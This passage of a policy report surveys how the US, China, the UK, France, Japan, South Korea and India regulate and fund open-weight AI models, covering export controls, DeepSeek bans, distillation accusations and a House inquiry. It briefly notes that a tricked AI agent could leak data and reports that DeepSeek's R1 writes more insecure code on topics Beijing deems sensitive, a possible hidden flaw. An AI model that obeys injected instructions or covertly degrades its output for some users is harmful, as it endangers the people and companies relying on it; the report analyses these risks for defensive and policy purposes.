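Since the rule was withdrawn, the US has had no general licence requirement for weights based on a model's size. An American laboratory would still have to comply with embargoes and rules against supplying weapons programmes, and it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received if Commerce thought the model dangerous. Such a letter would be most effective while the laboratory still held the only copy of the weights.

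If a Chinese laboratory had the same model, it would exceed China's parameter threshold by half a trillion parameters. Under the draft, the laboratory could offer an API from its servers in China without an export licence. It would need an automatic licence to run the model on its own servers in Singapore or to publish the weights, and an ordinary licence to sell them privately to the foreign bank. If MOFCOM decided that the model fell under the malicious-code entry, the laboratory could not lawfully export the controlled technology. For now, it would only have to register, and only if publishing counts as an export under the announcement.

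The laboratory could also redesign the model to have 1.9 trillion parameters, with the same 200 billion active for each token. Its training compute would hardly change, and it would fall below both numerical thresholds. It would still need a licence if it ranked in the global top ten on any accepted measure, which a strong model from a leading laboratory could easily do. The ranking test makes the thresholds harder to evade, but it also makes it much harder to predict which models will need a licence.

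### The incentives to publish, and to publish early

Both countries' controls are looser for open weights than for private sales to foreign customers. The diffusion rule would have let an American developer avoid a licence by publishing its model's weights. Few would have published for that reason, because a laboratory earns far more from a closed model than it would save on licences, and it could have sent the weights to most companies in allied countries without one. The exemption would have mattered mostly to companies such as Meta that had other reasons to publish.

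China's draft gives a stronger reason to publish early. A model released before the catalogue takes effect would count as public technology, so its developer could avoid the new licensing procedure for that version. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds. The incentive is small if automatic licences arrive within days, because publishing early then saves only a little paperwork, but much stronger if developers fear that officials will start asking questions or that a model might fall under the malicious-code entry.

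Some pressures discourage a rushed release. Leading laboratories depend on the government for filings, computing subsidies and contracts, so an executive who publishes a model to escape a pending rule risks annoying the officials who will apply it. Registration also means MOFCOM may already know about the plan. Rushing is also bad for safety, since the easiest way to publish sooner is to test less.

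MOFCOM could remove most of this incentive by publishing the procedure for automatic licences, with a fixed time limit for decisions, before the catalogue takes effect. A US agency that gave notice of a new control on weights would create an even stronger incentive to publish early, because a model published before the rule would fall outside the regulations altogether. The agency could act without notice, as Commerce did in June, but then the developers and researchers who understand the technology would have no chance to point out mistakes.

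## Rules aimed at Chinese open-weight models

China has drafted controls on what its companies send abroad, and other governments have restricted what their own agencies and citizens may use, beginning with DeepSeek in January 2025. Most of these restrictions apply to DeepSeek's app and don't affect its weights, although politicians often call them bans on a Chinese model.

### The app, the hosted service and the weights

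DeepSeek's app and website send every message to the company, whose privacy policy says it stores the data in China. When a business connects its own product to DeepSeek's API, its customers' data also goes to DeepSeek, even if they have never heard of the company. But a business that downloads the weights, or pays an American cloud provider to run them, sends no data to DeepSeek.

A file of weights cannot send data to its developer, but the software around it might. A download can include program code, and files in some formats can run hidden code when opened. An AI agent with internet access could also send data out if an attacker tricked it. A company that downloads the model can check the code, choose safer formats and limit what the agent can reach, but someone using the app cannot.

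The main orders against DeepSeek differ in which of these uses they cover:

| Order | App | Hosted service | Weights on other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025: stop processing Italians' data | yes | yes | no |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025: no new downloads of the app | yes | no | no |
| Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025: no app on state devices | yes | partly | no |
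| Taiwan, early 2025: no use by public agencies | yes | yes | unclear |
| Australia, February 2025: no use on federal government systems | yes | yes | unclear |
| US Department of Homeland Security, made public October 2026: no use on federal civilian systems | yes | yes | probably |

Italy's authority issued its order after DeepSeek claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italian hospitals could still run R1 on their own machines. South Korea halted new downloads of the app, but existing users could keep using it and the website stayed open. The regulator later found that the app had sent users' messages to a company affiliated with ByteDance. Downloads resumed in April 2025 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Both orders suited the problem, which was personal data leaving the country.

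The bans on official use are worded more broadly. Australia told its agencies to remove all "DeepSeek products, applications and web services", and an official could read "products" to include the weights. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in any capacity. Such bans are easy to follow, but they restrict a copy on an offline machine as strictly as an app that sends messages to China.

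The Homeland Security order bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes it as excluding the company's technology, which would include its weights. But the order names only DeepSeek. As reported, it would not have prevented a federal website from using an Alibaba model in September to help people search proposed regulations, a use described in a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times.

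### Distillation as a ground for sanctions

American officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. Companies routinely distil their own models, but leading American developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In April 2026 a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract abilities from American systems, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. Congressional investigators wrote that month that Chinese firms had generated millions of interactions through fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that on 22 July the White House science director said Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. He also said Moonshot had trained models on advanced systems it was not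 authorised to obtain. The FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of intellectual property theft through distillation, but by mid-November it had not done so. The administration would first need to establish what the theft consisted of. Using false accounts is fraud and a breach of contract, but it is less clear whether a model's answers belong to the company that runs it, since American copyright law generally protects only human authorship.

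The accusations also do not show how much Chinese models gained. The House investigators concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on extracted abilities. Evidence that a laboratory harvested answers supports the charge of misconduct, but measuring the benefit would require comparing its model with one trained without those answers. The investigators also found that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers, so some of the help came through ordinary trade.

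Sanctions would work best against a company's paid services. The Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, so sanctioning Moonshot would stop them from buying its API. The effect on free downloads of a model's weights is less certain. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction self-executing cryptocurrency programs that nobody could own or control. A company running downloaded weights could make a similar but weaker argument, since the developer usually still claims rights under a licence.

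The Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The listing does not stop American companies from downloading Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### What the House investigators found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began an inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb, the rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that they asked the companies why they had chosen Chinese models and requested their communications with the developers. In July the committees wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company. They published their report on 20 November under the names of their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. According to the accompanying announcement, the House Select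 Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones.

The three companies use Chinese models in different ways:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. It told Reuters that it runs only a few Chinese models, all through approved US-based providers, and that most of its AI work uses American ones.
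- Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after releasing it. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".
- DoorDash has authorised several families of Chinese models and sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

All three companies had already attracted attention for using Chinese models, so they are not evidence of how common the practice is. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese models are widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

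The companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of proprietary ones. According to Uren (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare, the committees said American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At 30 times the price, a company paying $5,000 a month for 10 billion tokens, or $0.50 per million, would instead pay $150,000.

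This is the maximum difference, and a lower price per token does not always make a finished task cheaper, because some models need more tokens or more attempts. CAISI compared costs by task and found a smaller and less consistent advantage. The committees also did not estimate the cost to a company of running the weights on its own machines, the only arrangement that keeps its data entirely under its control.

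### How strong the security evidence is

The committees make a good case that powerful Chinese models help criminals. They cite GLM-5.3's cyber abilities and the attacks on South Korean banks, and say that anyone can strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. But any open-weight model with the same abilities would pose this danger, including an American one.

There is less evidence that Chinese models endanger the companies that run them. The committees say the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. Uren finds this vague and suspects it is true of any AI system. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

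In its April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited three studies. One was CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In another, the network company Cisco found that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. These results show weak safeguards, which a company can partly offset with its own filters. In the third, more worrying study, the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

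CrowdStrike's finding supports the claim about hidden flaws, because every copy of the weights would have the same fault and a normal coding test would miss it. The finding does not show sabotage, because training a model to follow the Communist Party's positions could have had this effect by accident.

For example, DoorDash guards against such flaws by checking each model file against a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, and accepting only secure file formats. The hash check detects changes made to the file after publication, but not flaws the developer put in it, so DoorDash also treats the model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted. This limits the damage regardless of what caused the flaw.

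### Procurement bans and the disclosure plan

The committees' 12 recommendations include banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and other components inside a product. The committees also want a national programme for American open-weight models, with lawful access to leading closed models for training. This would amount to licensed distillation, and Uren expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be appalled.

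Agencies could enforce the ban within their own systems, but contractors are harder to check. A defence supplier might write software with a coding tool without knowing that the tool's model was built from a Chinese one, as Cursor's was. The supplier could truthfully certify compliance only if it had an inventory of the AI models it uses, and small suppliers would have to get that information from every company whose software they use.

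The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the plan, reported in mid-November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this "name and shame" campaign, as Reuters called it, would discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the proposal, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

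Disclosure would cost Airbnb almost nothing, and its value depends on what companies have to disclose. If Airbnb disclosed only that it uses Qwen, customers could think that Alibaba receives their messages, which Airbnb denies. A better rule would require companies to name the original model, the company that runs it and the country that receives the data. It would also have to cover derivative models, or companies could avoid it by fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

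The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also wants testing standards for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. These standards would cover the arrangement Airbnb describes and give companies more information than a label would. But 72 hours is a short deadline, given that CAISI has taken weeks to publish its results.

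### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would require the government to promote the use of "qualified" open models in domestic and foreign trade. The government would also have to regularly warn the public about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries, a legal category that includes China. The bill would not ban any models.

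The bill advanced around the start of September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The committee that advanced it was probably House Energy and Commerce, which handles interstate trade and includes Evans. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December, so it, like the FRONTIER Act, could lapse when this Congress ends.

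The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accuses the bill's sponsors of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper is not a neutral source, but part of its criticism is fair. Users can remove the safeguards from American open models too, and a warning that covers only foreign models would not help a company compare the two. Publishing the same tests for both would address the criticism and probably persuade more buyers.

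### Whether origin is a good test

The committees' main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In Smalley's article, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower initial price.

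The comparison is weaker for model weights, because a network operator needs spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. Users of a Chinese model depend on its developer for new versions. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Alibaba published no weights for its newest flagship. If new versions are restricted in these ways, a company that has adapted its product to Qwen would have to pay, stay on an ageing model or spend months moving to another. Cursor is considering such a move, but its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models, and most companies have no in-house alternative.

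A separate concern is that Chinese developers are subject to the National Intelligence Law and can be required to assist the state, as Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*. This is a strong argument against apps and hosted services, because the company holds data that officials might demand. When users run published weights themselves, the developer holds no such data. The state could still have demanded a hidden flaw before release, but without knowing who would use the model. A power grid or a defence contractor has good reason not to accept that risk, but it matters much less for a company sorting restaurant menus.

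CAISI's tests showed that censorship survives in the weights. It matters in a school's history tutor but hardly at all in a program that routes support tickets. Users can reduce it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors.

Broad restrictions would also take cheap tools away from ordinary users. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and said companies across many industries benefit from lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A ban on business use would not stop attackers, as Amodei argued in July. Ding and Anderson cite CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Such hackers would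 keep their copies despite a ban.

Any rule based on the origin of weights also has to define when a model stops being Chinese. Composer 2 is an American company's product, but it started as Kimi K2.5. If the rule ignored derivatives, developers could escape it with a short round of fine-tuning. If it covered every derivative of a Chinese model, it would affect most new derivative models, including versions that Americans had retrained and tested. Congress could exempt derivatives that passed published security tests, but it would then be hard to explain why the unmodified Chinese model should not be allowed to take the same tests.

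## How the UK, France, Japan, South Korea and India treat open models in law

The US and Chinese governments can directly influence the developers of most leading open-weight models. Other governments mostly deal with models that a foreign company has already published. The UK, France, Japan, South Korea and India have no national laws against publishing the weights of a powerful general-purpose model. Of these five countries, only France has a written exemption for its open-model developers, under the EU AI Act.

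### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, and ministers avoided promising one throughout 2026. In January, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the science department, told Parliament that the government does not speculate about future legislation and that existing rules apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February he said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. In July the government told the House of Lords about a "regulation for growth Bill" meant to help the country benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September it refused to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

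The UK regulates AI at the point of use, so a bank answers to the financial regulator for its chatbot, and the maker of a diagnostic tool answers to the medicines regulator. A developer that only uploads weights has no AI-specific duties, but neither does the developer of a closed model, so British law gives openness no advantage.

General law can still apply to the weights themselves. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under copyright law, because its weights do not store the pictures used to train it. That helps anyone who trains a model abroad and distributes it in Britain, though a higher court could disagree. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI tool made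 or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A fine-tuned copy of an ordinary image model could be such a tool. The proposed offence is much narrower than one covering general-purpose weights, and criminalising possession is easier to justify when the file has no lawful use.

The UK government has said little about open models in general. It did not sign the 2025 Paris declaration, which endorsed open-source AI, but the government's stated objections were about global governance and national security. In July 2025 it announced a fellowship, funded by Meta, for engineers to build open-source AI tools for public services. Its main work on the risks of open models is UK AISI's testing.

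### France

France cannot set its own rules for developers of general-purpose models, because the EU AI Act applies directly and only the European Commission supervises those developers. France did influence the Act during negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the negotiators' term for general-purpose models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

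The position matched the interests of Mistral, which had published its first open-weight model that September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead of models, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. President Macron kept up the criticism after negotiators reached a deal in December, warning that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce.

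France lost the main argument, since the EU AI Act puts binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, but it did better on open source. The European Parliament's June 2023 text exempted open-source components but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption. The final Act relieves open models without systemic risk of most documentation duties. France pressed for lighter treatment in the negotiations that produced this change, but other governments and open-source groups wanted it too, so it is hard to say how much France contributed to it.

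In February 2024, weeks after member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a flagship model with closed weights. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The episode shows the risk of writing a law around one company's release policy, but the exemption does not depend on Mistral. It covers only what a developer publishes openly. Mistral therefore qualifies for a model under the permissive Apache licence, but not for one it limits to research, such as Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024.

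France can still enforce data-protection law against its developers. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, has said a model may itself fall under the EU's privacy rules if people can extract personal data from it. Under its guidance, open publication can count in a developer's favour because outsiders can inspect the model, but it is also a risk because the developer cannot correct copies that others hold. A French laboratory therefore needs to test what its model has memorised before publishing it.

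### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act places almost no duties on companies. They must cooperate with government measures, but there are no penalties. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance or advice. The Act also sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. The government says it wants to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

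Japan's more detailed expectations are in the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the communications and economy ministries updated to version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines include a section for companies that work on the most advanced systems, based on the Hiroshima Process principles, which the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Under the accompanying G7 code of conduct, developers should assess risks before and after deployment and invest in security, which may include protecting model weights.

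Japan needs no open-source exemption because the Act does not penalise any release. The binding rules are in existing law, including the Copyright Act, whose Article 30-4 has allowed developers to train on protected works in most cases since 2019. It applies to both open and closed developers. For a laboratory that gives its weights away, Article 30-4 is probably more valuable than any exemption from paperwork, because such a laboratory has little revenue to pay for licences.

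### South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the five with a national statute that imposes safety duties on powerful models. It enacted the law, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 21 January 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an Enforcement Decree that fills in the details.

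The Act binds "AI business operators", according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점*. The term covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products with it. Their duties depend on the type of AI they provide:

- Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output.
- Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring and lending, must protect users, keep a human in charge and document what they do.
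- Providers of "high-performance" AI have extra safety duties.

The South Korean ministry's draft decree set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). An operator whose system exceeds the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry on both. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted.

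Korean officials' claim that these frontier safety duties were a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*) is doubtful. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, though without fines, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean Act.

The threshold is the same as California's and excludes the same efficient Chinese models. So in practice the safety duties apply to a few American laboratories, nearly all of which keep their best models closed.

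South Korea's AI Basic Act does not exempt open releases. Article 4 excludes only AI used solely for national defence or security. However, the Act covers a laboratory that only uploads weights only if the laboratory counts as an operator that provides AI, which is not settled. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the statute gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain each duty applies to and leaves this to the decree and the ministry's guidelines. The natural reading of "develops and provides" includes a company that publishes a model for others to build on. If the ministry wanted to spare open developers, it could read "provides" more narrowly or treat a free upload as something other than business.

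A Korean start-up might download a Chinese model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sell banks a tool built on it for assessing loan applicants. The Chinese laboratory is below the safety threshold, but the start-up provides high-impact AI, so it has to arrange human oversight, keep records and make an effort to assess the effect on applicants' rights. It may lack the information about training data that it needs for this assessment, and it has no contract with the laboratory. The Act can also require foreign laboratories above certain revenue and user thresholds to appoint a Korean representative, a duty that the EU waives for exempt open models. A laboratory that only gives away weights would probably fall below those thresholds.

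Enforcement is light. Yoo reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised not to impose fines for a time. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a leading laboratory, although the ministry can also order an operator to correct violations.

The South Korean government's policy papers favour domestic models more clearly than open ones. One of the 12 fields in the national AI action plan for 2026–2028 is securing models, but none is open source. In May 2026, a state-funded institute published a study of how to promote open-source AI, *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안* (권, 2026), but it opens with a note that it may differ from the ministry's official position.

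### India

Of the five countries, India came closest to a licensing requirement. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told online platforms that they needed explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked only for labels warning users that the output might be wrong. Because the first version was aimed at platforms, it could have put pressure on sites that host weights as well as on chatbot providers.

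The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the same ministry published on 5 November 2025, take a lighter approach. They state that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights cover many of the risks. They list seven principles, one of which is "Innovation over Restraint", and recommend voluntary commitments, an incident database and a group of officials to coordinate policy. They impose no duties on developers and contain no separate rules for open weights. India's support for openness is clearer in its diplomacy, for instance in the technology minister's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*.

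India's binding rules apply to services. Since February 2026, platforms that let people create synthetic images, audio or video have had to label the results. The rules cover a website that runs an image model, but probably not a laboratory that publishes one. Copyright may matter more to developers. In December 2025, a government working paper proposed letting AI companies train on protected works in return for royalties based on revenue. If India adopted this scheme, a developer that earned nothing from its weights might owe little or nothing, which would be an advantage for open release.

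### What replaces an exemption

| Country | AI-specific duties for a developer that only publishes weights | What open release changes | What the government relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | none | nothing | sector regulators, testing by UK AISI |
| France | the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | fewer duties, if the model qualifies | EU law |
| Japan | cooperation with government measures, without penalties | nothing | voluntary guidelines |
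| South Korea | safety duties above 10^26 FLOP, if publishing counts as providing AI | nothing in the Act | a high threshold, light enforcement |
| India | none | nothing | existing law, voluntary commitments |

Only the EU gives developers a legal reason to publish their models. Britain, Japan and India, the most permissive governments, place no more AI-specific duties on closed developers than on open ones. Their laws also don't explicitly protect open developers. If Britain passes a frontier AI law after a serious incident, its open developers will have to argue for an exemption when Parliament is unlikely to be sympathetic.

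Under all five systems, a company that offers users a product built on an open model bears most of the legal duties, and outside the EU the model's developer doesn't have to tell that company how the model was trained or tested. Requiring large developers to provide a small amount of documentation would help these companies, but Japan or India would find it hard to enforce such a rule against a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no local office.

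### Dependence on models from abroad

Strict release rules would do little for a country without a leading developer, because the companies that publish the best models are outside its jurisdiction. South Korea already had its AI Basic Act when its banks were attacked in the autumn of 2026, and a lower compute threshold would not have stopped the attacker from running the DeepSeek model on their own computer. A permissive stance therefore gives up less safety in such a country than it would in the United States or China. It also lets local companies run strong models on their own machines, and the hardware for this is getting easier to buy. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes laptops, due in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion parameters.

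A government-backed project that builds on open-weight models depends on whoever publishes the next one, and that can be a foreign developer even when the project produces a national model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they built their model, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work.

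China's draft export controls could mark a shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights, according to CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 essay by Vivek Chilukuri on the consequences for AI sovereignty. Thorbecke is more cautious in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. China has used its export-control catalogue this way before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times.

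If China cut off access to its new open models, the immediate loss would be modest. Users would keep the models they had, and by Raschka's figures for early December, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. A country that switched would lose about three months of progress and have to adapt and test its products again. The loss would grow if American developers, with less competition, published less. Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models face this uncertainty about future releases, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

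Closed American models carry a more abrupt risk. A June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere at once. Lawfare connects the order with several releases that followed within days, including one by Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana also advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. The timing proves little about why these models were built, since training and testing a model takes longer than that, but it does show that their makers thought customers wanted models without that risk.

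A second kind of dependence is on the supplier's other technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) warns that a free model can bring a foreign supplier's cloud, chips and standards with it. It notes that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. Another Lawfare article compares this with China's telecoms exports. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over its network. The comparison is persuasive for a ministry that buys a complete Chinese cloud service, but much less so for one that downloads the same weights and runs them on servers it chose itself.

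The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments without frontier developers build the skills to adapt any model. In the foreword, Ukraine's acting digital minister gives the example of Ukraine, which based its national model on Google's Gemma, reasoning that sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer. These skills make it easier to change suppliers, but they do not produce a new base model if every supplier stops publishing.

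Governments could also keep their own verified copies of open models. Storage costs almost nothing, since even Kimi K3's weights fit on a single large hard drive. A national archive of tested models, with their licences and the software needed to run them, would protect hospitals and ministries if models were suddenly withdrawn from hosting platforms. They would probably have a year or two before the archived models became too outdated for demanding work.

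## Public money for open-weight models

Governments can also fund open-weight models and attach conditions that regulators usually cannot impose. No law described so far compels a developer to publish its weights, but a funding agreement can. It can also require the release of training data and code, which commercial developers usually keep private. Funders outside China vary widely in how much they require, while Chinese subsidies go mostly to AI in general.

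### What each kind of support can require

Public support takes four main forms, and the funder's leverage differs in each.

A grant pays a developer for agreed work, so the agreement can require the developer to deliver weights, data and code. If the funder pays in instalments, it can withhold money if the developer doesn't release them.

Free or subsidised computing time covers the most expensive input to model development. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. A funder can ask for a publication plan before it allocates time, but it loses most of its leverage once training ends, because the developer then has the weights and needs no more computing time. In a 2024 European Commission contest, four start-ups shared €1 million and eight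 million hours on EU supercomputers. The Commission expected them to publish their models for non-commercial use or, failing that, their research findings. Models released under a non-commercial licence would not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's own AI Act.

A government can write reuse rights into its procurement contracts. The Tony Blair Institute recommends using public purchasing to support open standards and reusable components. This approach should work well when a ministry pays a company to adapt an existing model, but it works badly for a base model that the supplier also sells, since the supplier would raise its price or decline the contract.

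A public laboratory needs no contract because the state or a university already controls the weights. Its budget has to cover staff and machines, and it competes with private companies for both.

### The main programmes

| Programme | Public support | What recipients publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's open models (US) | $75 million, plus $77 million from Nvidia | weights, data and code |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | about €21 million of a €37 million budget, plus supercomputer time | weights, data and code, as planned |
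| Apertus (Switzerland) | over 20 million francs and 10 million processor hours for the wider research initiative | weights, data and code |
| GENIAC (Japan) | half or two-thirds of computing costs | benchmark results; weights if the developer chooses |
| National foundation model contest (South Korea) | about 530 billion won ($390 million) | weights, in the leading teams' releases |
| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years | weights, in some projects |
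| SEA-LION (Singapore) | S$70 million (about $52 million) for the national language-model programme | weights |

The budgets are not directly comparable because India's total covers data centres, training and support for start-ups as well as models. One recipient, the start-up Sarvam, received subsidised time on about 4,000 advanced chips and published models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026.

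The American award has the clearest openness terms. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build a "fully open" set of models for American scientists. The agency presented the award as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan. Nvidia is contributing technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*. The project runs for five years, and Ai2 will release complete weights and training data, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*.

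Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that publishing everything makes public money go further. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work that never reaches the final model. It publishes what it learns from that work so that other teams can skip the experiments that failed, whereas closed laboratories keep those lessons to themselves. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research, but the reasoning is sound and gives funders a good reason to ask for data and code as well as weights.

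Ai2 switched on the project's computing cluster in May 2026. By then it had released Molmo 2, whose 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key image and video benchmarks. It had also released a 7-billion-parameter language model that in some cases learned as much as earlier ones from roughly half the data. On 30 November Ai2 published Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with copies saved throughout training so researchers can study how abilities develop. These models are meant for research and would not suit a company looking for a substitute for Kimi K3.

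Public funding does not guarantee that a project keeps its staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both Ai2's Olmo language models and the NSF project. Ai2's main private backer had come to prefer applied AI to expensive base models. The NSF award continues under Noah Smith, but the five-year public programme is still vulnerable to changes in a private donor's priorities.

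Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres began work on the EU's OpenEuroLLM in February 2025, with funding for three years. They must apply separately for time on the EU's shared supercomputers, so their cash budget understates the support they receive.

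South Korea runs its programme as a knockout competition. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to drop some after each round of tests until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver and the AI subsidiary of the games company NC, leaving LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, though it then reopened a place for another team. Unlike a single grant, the contest gives companies a reason to keep improving, but it also spends early money on teams that are later eliminated.

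### How the budgets compare with private spending

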